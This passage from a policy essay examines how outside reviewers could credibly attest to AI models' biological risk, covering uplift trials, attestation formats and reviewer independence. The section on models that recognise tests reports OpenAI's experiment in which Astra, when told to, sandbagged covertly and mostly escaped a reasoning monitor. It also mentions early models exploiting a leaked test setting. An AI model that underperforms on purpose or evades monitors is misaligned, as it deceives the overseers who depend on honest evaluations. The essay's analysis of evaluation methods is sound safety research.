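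*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) is about evaluators who work inside AI companies, and mainly about the companies' own use of AI, but the publication problem is the same for biology. One option it discusses is an exit clause, which lets a developer block publication of the findings but still requires disclosure of the review's purpose and dates. Charnock and colleagues think the clause might persuade more companies to take part, but they warn that a bare notice of a review can create a false sense of security. I expect careful readers who knew about the clause would instead infer that the findings were bad, because a company with good findings would have little reason to use it.

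Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer that can commission reviews whenever it likes may be more willing to do so when it expects good news, so the absence of a review also becomes a clue. A fixed schedule removes that choice.

A format fixed before testing does the same for the contents. The developer and the reviewer would agree on the headings, the level of detail under each and the publication date before anyone knew the results. If every attestation leaves out the threat scenario, its absence from a particular one reveals nothing. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes something close to this. The network, which includes the US and British governments, considers it best practice for evaluators to draft, review and approve their experiments and reports of results before setting up the model. The document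 covers automated tests but not red-teaming or uplift trials, though a reviewer could draft the report first for those too.

A fixed format still has to include the verdict, which will sometimes be bad. Publishing a bad verdict is usually tolerable, because developers already announce when they are treating a model as High or as having CB-1 abilities. An unexpected way past the safeguards of a model on the market is harder to handle. The format could put everything about safeguards in a supplement that always comes out, say, 90 days later, so that the delay would not signal a problem.

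A public warning may prompt competitors, as well as attackers, to act. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can warn others about a dangerous ability only once it has verifiable evidence of it. The warning therefore also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, and a competitor may respond by making its next research investment sooner. Even so, in the model, warnings lower the risk of a shared accident overall if reducing that risk is the laboratory's only reason for warning. This result is theoretical and concerns accidents rather than weapons. It gives reviewers a reason to leave out how a developer achieved an ability, but not to withhold the warning.

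### What an attestation can state

Most of what readers need is information about the review, which is much less hazardous than information about biology.

| Item | What to state | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | The kind of attacker and harm, such as novices and known agents | The particular agent and the steps tested |
| Model version | Its name and date, its tools, and whether it was the released or a helpful-only version | Prompts that got past safeguards |
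| Access | What the reviewers saw, and which requests the developer refused | The contents of hazardous files |
| Hours | Dates and total working time | Nothing |
| Expertise | The reviewers' fields and experience | Names, if publishing them would endanger anyone |
| Baseline | What the reviewers compared the model with, such as the internet or an older model | Hazardous sample answers |
| Confidence | A probability, or a word with a defined range | Nothing |
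| Dissent | How many reviewers disagreed, and why | Hazardous details in their reasons |
| Redactions | How many, on what grounds, and whether they affect the conclusion | The redacted text |
| Expiry | A date, and any events that would end the attestation sooner | Nothing |
| Funding | Who paid, on what terms, and any other ties | Nothing |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has a similar list for audits of AI companies. It adds that auditors should explain why they excluded a risk from their review, for instance because they ran out of resources or the company denied them access. Readers should view the company very differently depending on which of these was the reason.

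Auditors also have terms for the strength of a conclusion. "Reasonable assurance" requires sufficient and appropriate evidence. Some standards allow "limited assurance", which rests on fewer checks or restricted access, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). A reviewer who had read only the developer's summaries of its red-teaming could offer limited assurance at most.

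Words for probability need defined ranges. In the standard that US intelligence analysts use, the 6.6% risk in the earlier example is "very unlikely" and the 1.2% risk is "almost no chance". RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* borrows that scale but merges the two lowest categories, so both risks would get the same score. The framework acknowledges that grouping small probabilities can hide differences of orders of magnitude in the expected harm, so a reviewer assessing a possible pandemic should give a number.

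METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives separate verdicts on an AI company's claims, much as Anderson did on the surveillance powers. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Of the 15 claims METR graded, it agreed with ten and mostly agreed with four. It was uncertain about the other, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR accepted the overall conclusion but found significant problems with the reasoning behind it. It also disclosed that its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, and not only from Anthropic's evidence.

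METR also assessed the five redactions in the public version. It considered what kind of material was missing, whether Anthropic had given the right reasons, whether the cuts fairly balanced the interests of the company and the public, and whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements. It found the cuts reasonable overall, although it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. SecureBio's rule covers only the last of these four questions, since it requires SecureBio to disclose whether redactions affect its conclusions.

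An attestation should list both the redactions and the kinds of unpublished evidence behind each conclusion, because a company can leave evidence out of a report without redacting anything. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its account of automated AI research, yet that account relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public can't see.

Reservations can also be specific without being dangerous. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5 1* urges Anthropic to enlist more experts and criticizes the company for developing no new automated tests for its CB-2 threshold since at least 28 May 2026. Readers can follow up on both points, and neither would help anyone make a weapon.

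The expiry date matters because models and safeguards change quickly. Charnock and colleagues list events that should prompt a new review, including a large gain in ability, access to more tools or computing power, and a safeguard failure. The same events could end an attestation early. Tools deserve particular attention in biology, given how much they changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results in 2024.

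### Rewriting a vague statement

Here is an invented statement of the vague kind:

> Independent experts have reviewed the biological safety testing of Model X and found no significant cause for concern.

The reviewers could have written this instead, again with invented details:

> We are two virologists, a former weapons inspector and a specialist in testing AI. Between 3 and 28 August, we spent 310 hours assessing whether Model X gives material help to people who have a biology degree but no experience of virology and want to make a known biological weapon. Help is material if it at least doubles their chance of success compared with using the internet and the AI models on sale in January. We read all 46 of the developer's red-teaming transcripts and tested both the released version and a helpful-only version. The developer refused to show us its threat scenarios. Three of us put the chance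 that the helpful-only version gives material help at 5%. The fourth puts it at 15%, because none of the tests involved laboratory work. We did not assess help to experts or help with new biological agents. The developer removed two passages from our report, one for public safety and one to protect a trade secret. Neither affects our conclusion. This statement expires on 28 February, or sooner if the developer retrains the model or gives it new scientific tools. The developer paid us a fixed fee and could not veto publication.

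The longer version names no agent, technique or step, but readers do learn that the developer refused a request and that one reviewer thinks the risk is three times as high as the others do. These facts make it less comforting in places than the vague statement, which would have been true with or without them.

If the result had been bad, most of the wording could have stayed the same. The reviewers could have reported that the helpful-only version gave material help, and said whether the released version's safeguards blocked it, without identifying which part of the work it helped with. SecureBio did much the same in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

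Experience with scientific papers suggests that careful editing is usually enough. After the bird flu dispute, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to give extra review to papers that someone could misuse. According to the National Academies, Michael Imperiale, who had served on the flu board, said the society had asked authors for changes but had not rejected any paper over safety or security concerns. An attestation should be easier to edit than a paper, because it doesn't have to let other scientists repeat the work.

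### Sealing the full report

Readers of even a very specific attestation have to trust that the full report supports it. A reviewer can at least publish the report's hash, which makes it possible to prove later that nobody has rewritten the report. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Changing one comma produces a different hash, and it is practically impossible to write another document with the same hash.

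Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed using hashes for nuclear disarmament in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. North Korea might refuse to hand over a list of its weapons sites because its enemies could use it to choose targets. Under the proposal, North Korea would calculate a hash for each site, combine the hashes in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until only one hash was left. Publishing that last hash would commit the country to the whole list. It could then reveal one site at a time, along with the few hashes needed to show that the site had been on the original list, while keeping the other sites secret.

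A reviewer could treat the chapters of a report in the same way. The chapter on how the developer graded its tests might be published after a year while the one on threat scenarios stayed sealed. The reviewer would need to add a long random number to each chapter before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess a short passage such as "threshold crossed: yes", calculate its hash and see whether it matched.

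Anthropic (2026) already uses hashes for software flaws that its models discover. By 2 November 2026 its public ledger had 7,349 entries. At first an entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds a severity rating after telling the software's maintainers about the flaw, and it reveals the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay visible, so the company can't remove an embarrassing one unnoticed. The dates are weaker evidence, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. A reviewer of biological evidence should publish the hash where outsiders can confirm when it appeared.

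A hash proves that a document hasn't changed, but not that it is true or that the public summary is fair to it. Philippe and colleagues relied on site inspections to check whether North Korea's list was true. A sealed AI report would similarly need someone else to read it or a firm date for its release. Hashing is worth doing because it takes almost no effort and reveals nothing dangerous, but it mainly protects against later tampering, which is probably not the public's biggest worry.

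### Delay, a second reviewer and a confidential annex

The Frontier Model Forum's rule is to publish details of a specific weakness once it has been fixed or a set period has passed. This works well for models that run on the developer's own servers, but much less well for downloadable models, because people can keep using old copies that still have the weakness. The period can also end before the weakness is fixed. Of the 5,087 software flaws Anthropic had reported by early November, it knew of patches for only 629.

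Biological details don't expire in the same way. Researchers who thought they had found a new botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence until treatments were available, rather than until a set date. But other scientists later found that a standard antitoxin worked against it, and restricting access to the sequence may have made that harder to discover. A delay is therefore safer if a few trusted specialists can examine the withheld material in the meantime.

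Delayed publication comes too late to influence a model's release, but it is useful for judging the reviewer. If the full report comes out after a year, readers can check whether the original statement was fair. A reviewer who expects that check has a reason to word the statement carefully.

A second reviewer can provide a check much sooner. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access be able to reproduce the key steps and reach similar conclusions. In biology, the second reviewer would ideally start from the evidence rather than the first reviewer's report, and both would publish hashes of their conclusions before comparing them. In the earlier example, if two reviewers issued the specific reassurance, the chance of material uplift would fall from 1.2% to about 0.14% if their errors were completely independent, but stay at 1.2% if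 they always made the same mistakes. It would probably be closer to 1.2% if both read the same transcripts, chosen by the developer. Each additional reviewer also increases the number of people who know the dangerous details.

The remaining option is a confidential annex for people who can act on those details. In particularly serious cases, Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators send a government body a largely unredacted report. This could get a dangerous finding to officials quickly without publishing it. But one expert who advised RAND on its framework cautioned that it is very hard to control where information goes once the government has it, even when officials are supposed to share it only with those who need it. Charnock and colleagues also note that courts may be able to compel disclosure of documents a company has shared. The annex should therefore contain only what its recipients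 need, not a complete set of transcripts.

Readers would also reasonably wonder whether the annex was more alarming than the public statement. The reviewer can address this by naming the bodies that received the annex and confirming that both documents state the same conclusion with the same confidence.

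## Whether anyone can certify that an AI model gives no meaningful help

One good experiment could show that an AI model helps people make biological weapons, but no experiment can show that it gives no help at all, because the true effect may be too small to detect. This matters most for reassuring conclusions, such as OpenAI's verdict that GPT-6 Astra doesn't reach its Critical threshold for biology. Before a reviewer can honestly sign such a conclusion, somebody has to decide how small an effect would be harmless, and then show that the real effect is smaller.

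### What a null result leaves open

Suppose 30 novices attempt a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help and all of them fail. If each had a 10% chance of success, all 30 would still fail about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042). By the usual 5% standard, the result rules out only success rates above about 9.5%. Dividing three by the number of participants gives roughly the same limit. The result therefore can't rule out a 9% success rate, which would be dangerously high for a weapon that could start an epidemic.

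Uplift is a difference between two groups, so measuring it takes many more people. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone and a model doubles that to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level, researchers need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 431

people in each group, or 435 by a slightly more exact formula. (The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.) With 75 people in each group, they would miss the doubling about four times out of five and could truthfully report "no significant difference".

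### Trials of planning

Two early trials found no significant uplift, though both used models that are long out of date. In January 2024 OpenAI reported a trial of GPT-4 with 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Some used only the internet, and the rest also used GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that the uplift was mild at most. But with 25 experts in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on experts, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

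In RAND's 2024 red-team study, 36 people worked on plans for biological attacks. Those with one AI model did slightly worse than those with only the internet, those with another did slightly better, and neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used ordinary public models and had trouble with refusals, whereas OpenAI had given its experts a research version of GPT-4 that refused less. RAND's result therefore reflected the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge of biology.

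By 2025 the results of planning trials had changed. In Anthropic's trial, the group using Claude without safeguards scored much higher than the internet group and wrote plans with substantially fewer critical failures. The company explained its stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 by saying that it "could no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic scientific training. This wording is careful, because Anthropic hadn't shown that a novice with Claude could make a weapon.

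Written plans also don't show whether people could carry them out in a laboratory. Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024 with eight people, some of whom had Claude, and saw no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well on the basic tasks, including those with only the internet, so Claude had little room to improve their results. Researchers at Los Alamos published a similar trial in December 2025, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to make a human protein. Those with OpenAI's o1 did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Both trials were far too small to establish that a model gives no meaningful help.

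### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with every known AI tool blocked. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

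The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

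The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks were so hard that few people in either group finished them, the opposite of the problem in Anthropic's pilot. Hong and colleagues calculated that, given the internet group's success rate, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

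The secondary results lean towards some uplift. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, a report could accurately say either that AI made no significant difference, citing the main result, or that it probably helped, citing the pooled estimate.

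Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. They warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project.

### Whether the participants got the most out of the models

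A trial measures what its participants manage to get out of a model, which may be much less than the model can offer. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in how to use AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, the models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the novices sometimes missed right answers that the models could have given. A determined attacker would also have longer to learn than the eight weeks in Active Site's trial.

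The newest work on the laboratory trial suggests that the models also contributed to participants' failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' notebooks and conversations. In the DNA task, people had to choose the right pieces and the right method on a computer before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, of whom 12 succeeded, so the other 44 seemed to have failed for lack of laboratory skill. But many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

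The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If novices had failed only because they lacked practice, the result might have held for several generations of models, but the next release can correct bad advice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that a novice's lack of hands-on experience is also weak protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills.

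No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), noted that four new leading models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The co-author proposed running such trials about every six months, regardless of when models are released, to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do.

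### Scores above every expert

Quicker tests could once rule out danger, because a model that knew less virology than virologists probably couldn't replace one. That argument no longer holds, because models now outscore the experts. In SecureBio's latest report, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, nearly three times the experts' average.

A score like that doesn't show that a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the details that matter. A novice may not know which details matter and may not recognize a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test built on raw experimental data, because tests that use figures selected for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.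 Similarly, according to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### The baseline, the size of the effect and the user

The amount of uplift depends on what people would have used instead. Active Site compared AI with an internet with AI removed, which shows what AI as a whole contributes. Few people in 2026 have to do without AI, so a company deciding whether to release a new model may care more about what that model adds to those already available.

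METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of that kind of comparison, though the task was to speed up a program for training AI and didn't involve biology. People worked for eight hours with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's final performance after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design is useful, but companies that used nothing else could lose track of the total increase across several models. A trial of 150 people would almost certainly miss a 30% increase in success, but five successive models that each raised success by 30% would together multiply it by 3.7.

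Hong and colleagues point out that nobody has agreed on how much uplift is "meaningful". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises against using "uplift" as the main term for these studies, because the word doesn't specify a study's design, the quantity it estimates or the direction of the effect. One way to quantify "meaningful" is to estimate how a given result would change real-world risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. By that standard the 2025 result is fairly reassuring, since its upper limit was about 2.6 times. But the forecast is only informed opinion, and the same forecasters had greatly overestimated how many novices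 would succeed.

The effect also depends on who is using the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes novices from experts in neighbouring fields, who can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and from specialists, who mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Specialists need less help to become dangerous, so a small gain for them may matter more than a large one for a novice. In a planning trial that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet, although even the best plans were not fully workable.

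Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with trained biologists. METR's post explains that one would be hard to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success at novel research is difficult to define, and the work would need closer oversight. The best evidence comes from randomized laboratory trials with novices, but OpenAI and Anthropic already treat their leading models as possibly able to help novices. The companies still give reassurances about the Critical and CB-2 thresholds, which mainly concern help to experts, but the evidence for those reassurances consists of computer-based tests and specialists' opinions.

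### OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, shows how a developer reaches such a reassurance. OpenAI ran four tests for its High threshold, which concerns novices, and Astra exceeded the warning level on three. As a precaution, OpenAI therefore treated the model as High.

On one of the three tests, which Gryphon Scientific helped to write, the result depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly (63.33%), while experts scored 80%. If the 16 questions it declined or didn't fully answer are counted as successes, its score rises to 90%. Testing a helpful-only version would have given a more direct answer, and OpenAI used one for most of its Critical tests.

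SecureBio handled refusals differently, leaving out the questions that Astra refused. On that basis it gave Astra 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score it had seen, while OpenAI's own figures for the same test were 55.78% before counting refusals as successes and 63.11% after. SecureBio's other results, which OpenAI summarized in the card, were mixed:

| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
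|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| World-Class Biology (highly specialized knowledge) | 67.6% | 61.6% |
| Rebuilding published biological AI tools (helpful-only Astra) | 69% | 83% |
| Getting DNA designs past suppliers' screening (helpful-only versions) | 0.726 | 0.728 |

One of Astra's answers on the screening test was the first from any model to get full marks on both of SecureBio's criteria, but SecureBio's experts doubted that the approach would be efficient or reliable enough in practice. These results don't suggest a large increase in ability, though they don't rule out that the model could help an expert.

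OpenAI's negative verdict was about the Critical threshold, which it assessed with four tests of biological prediction, three of them new. The tests use different scales, and on the last one a lower score is better.

| What the model had to predict | Threshold | Astra | Helpful-only Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 | Not given |
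| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| How well some bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

Astra scored below every threshold, most of them by a wide margin, so small errors in the scores wouldn't change the outcome. The thresholds themselves are the weak point. OpenAI wrote that setting a threshold "is difficult" for each of the three new tests. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a simple statistical forecast for the last test. The card doesn't show how far the 14 experts disagreed. OpenAI also has no evidence that a model scoring 0.59 on the protein test would be useless to a weapons maker while one scoring 0.61 would be useful. The company expects to change the thresholds as it learns more.

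OpenAI also retired two older Critical tests because of flaws, and deserves credit for explaining them. In one, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of the model worked out that there was always exactly one, because the name of a setting in the test environment included the words "single_true". Anyone who knew this could score about 20% by guessing, or about 59% if one success in four attempts was enough. Astra scored 0%, which suggests that it was usually naming several proteins or none, so its score may reflect the form of its answers as much as its grasp of biochemistry.

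In the other retired test, the model designed DNA sequences and another AI program graded them by predicting how well they would work. OpenAI concluded that it would become harder to tell whether a model had really improved or was only reproducing the grading program's mistakes.

The past thresholds OpenAI reports for these tests don't match the ones it gave earlier. In the Astra card, it says it used 30% for the protein test and a 90% win rate over a standard design program for the DNA test, both informed by a survey of 20 experts. In the GPT-5.5 card, published less than five months earlier, it gave 50% and 80%. OpenAI may have revised the figures between the two cards, but the Astra card doesn't mention a revision. The protein threshold became stricter and the DNA threshold looser, so there is no sign that OpenAI was moving them in its own favour. Both models scored far below either set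 of thresholds (0.4% and 13.82% for GPT-5.5, 0% and 11.27% for Astra), so the discrepancy didn't affect the outcome this time. It would matter for a model that scored 40% on the protein test, which would be below the threshold in the GPT-5.5 card but above the one in the Astra card.

### Models that recognize tests

All of this assumes that a model performs as well as it can. AI models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and could then underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI studied this by instructing Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and conceal that it was doing so. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A program that monitored its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would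 likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, and nothing in the card suggests that it held back in the biology tests. But a reviewer can no longer treat the lack of suspicious reasoning as good evidence that a low score is genuine. Astra did worse than the older Sol on both retired tests and on one of SecureBio's knowledge tests. Those drops probably have more ordinary causes, such as the form of the answers or extra safety training, though reviewers can't establish that from the scores alone. They could look for hidden ability by training a copy of the model further on similar tasks, since a model that was holding back might improve unusually fast. To do that, they would need much deeper access than a week of sending it questions.

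### Models that change after the review

A reviewer's finding applies to the version tested, and developers often keep changing a model until its release. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the outer filters off, one version refused 2.1% of requests in the screening test and its replacement, days later, refused all of them. That change made the model safer, but a developer could as easily loosen refusals after a review to please customers doing legitimate research.

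Users and other companies also change what a model can do. METR points out in its post that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a model more useful, by which time testing is long over. OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra card that its results are a lower bound, because better prompts, further training or longer runs could reveal greater capability.

The tests also change from one system card to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the Astra card. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) identifies further biology tests that were new to him, including one that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. Better tests are welcome, but they make it harder to judge whether successive verdicts mean the same thing.

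### Claims that a reviewer could certify

These obstacles rule out certifying that a model gives no meaningful help to anyone, but they still allow a claim with stated limits. Drug researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a cheap medicine is no worse than an expensive one. They first choose the largest difference they would accept, then run a trial big enough to show that the real difference is probably smaller.

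The laboratory trial already supports a claim of this kind. A 95% confidence interval calculated from its published counts puts the effect of AI on completing the three tasks between a decrease of about 10 percentage points and an increase of about 7. So eight weeks with the leading models of mid-2025 probably didn't raise novices' chance of success by more than about seven points. METR's post gives a rise of 15 points as an example of a result that would matter for policy, and the trial is strong evidence that an effect that large is very unlikely for those models and participants.

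A tighter limit requires a larger trial. If 5% of people succeed with or without the model, researchers using a one-sided test at the 5% level need about 235 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of five percentage points. They need about 5,900 in each group to rule out a rise of one point, and no trial is large enough to rule out every possible rise. Somebody therefore has to choose the limit, and it should depend partly on how many people might try to make a weapon. If a hundred people made a serious attempt, a rise of one point would add one success on average, and even one could be unacceptable if the weapon could cause a pandemic.

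A bounded claim could look like this, with invented details:

> We randomly assigned 480 people with no laboratory training to two groups of 240. One group could use the internet and the AI models on sale in March. The other could also use the helpful-only version of Model X dated 4 May. Everyone had eight weeks and received 20 hours of training in using AI. Our three tasks were completed by 12 people without Model X and 14 with it. Before the trial, we chose a rise of five percentage points in the completion rate as the smallest that would concern us. At 95% confidence, the real rise was smaller than that. We did not study trained biologists, new biological agents or later versions of the model.

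A government could use this statement to decide whether to strengthen safeguards against novices, and a critic could dispute the five-point limit or the choice of tasks.

For experts, a reviewer would have to settle for a weaker claim. One option is to collect unpublished research problems that specialists have failed to solve, on harmless subjects but with difficulties similar to those of making a weapon, and give them to a helpful-only model. If it solved none of 60, its true success rate on problems of that kind would probably be below 5%. The claim would depend on how closely the problems resembled weapons work, and a reviewer with access to classified intelligence could help most in judging that.

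Even a well-supported claim that a model gives no meaningful help is safer to rely on when the developer can act if it turns out to be wrong. METR proposes a trial every six months, assuming that a company can strengthen the safeguards on a released model if a later trial finds uplift. A company can't do this with downloadable models, so a reviewer should ask for a tighter limit before they are released.

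## Who appoints, pays and can silence the reviewer

A reviewer who demands stronger evidence before a release can cost a developer weeks of sales. The developer usually chose that reviewer and can choose a different one for its next model. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for audits of AI companies, notes that outsiders mostly get access to private information through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can therefore influence when a review happens, what it covers and how much of it others can read. Government institutes answer to political superiors rather than clients.

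### Repeat work and scarce experts

OpenAI pays its outside assessors the same whatever they find. That removes the crudest incentive to be lenient, but evaluators may still hope for more work. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator charges a developer $500,000 per model and tests three models a year. A harsh report adds a 20% chance that the developer will go elsewhere for the next three years. The evaluator's expected loss is

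0.2 × 3 × 3 × $500,000 = $900,000,

almost twice its fee for the harsh report. An evaluator that works for nothing faces a similar calculation, because it has much less to report if it loses access to unreleased models.

Concern for reputation gives evaluators a reason to be strict, since one known to be lenient isn't much use to anyone. This works best when readers can check the evaluator's judgment, as a restaurant critic's readers can by trying the food. Readers of a report on biological red-teaming can't see the transcripts, so a lenient evaluator could keep its good reputation for years.

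A developer can also withdraw access without threatening anyone. Anthropic reportedly left UK AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1. There is no evidence that this was a punishment, but UK AISI had no legal right to insist on taking part, and every reviewer who depends on invitations knows that the developer may not invite them again.

People also move between evaluators and developers. One METR evaluator discussed a job with Anthropic while assessing the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for moves in both directions and mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. In biology, a strict version of these rules could leave hardly anyone to do the work. For example, excluding everyone with financial ties to developers would rule out SecureBio, the evaluator that has published the most about OpenAI's recent models.

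The shortage of experts also affects who designs the rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several co-authors who work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out the kind of reviews it recommends. These co-authors wrote as individuals, and their recommendations may well be right, but it isn't surprising that they prefer a market of private auditors to relying entirely on governments.

### Political control of public reviewers

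The US commerce secretary can change CAISI's job at will, as Howard Lutnick did when he renamed it in June 2025. CAISI was created by a secretary's decision and has no law of its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic, one of the two companies whose models the institute had tested for the joint reports. Nothing suggests that the prospect of such a job affected those reports, but a cooling-off period would have delayed her move.

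The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill drafted in June, would establish a federal AI centre by law, making it harder for a later secretary to close or redirect. The president could probably still dismiss its head, since *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves Congress little room to prevent that.

Secrecy makes political interference harder to detect. Under the June 2026 executive order, companies can give the government up to 30 days to assess a leading model before its release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as leading, according to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. If the agency leaves a model out, outsiders can't tell whether it had a technical reason or was favouring the developer.

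That possibility deserves some attention because people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports President Trump. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). No evidence connects these donations to any test result. But if a government reviewer publishes only a sentence or two about a model, as CAISI did through OpenAI for GPT-5.5, readers have little evidence to rule out a connection.

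### The four assurance levels

Independence does not help a reviewer who sees too little of the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence readers can have in the findings.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The peak of current practice |
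| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

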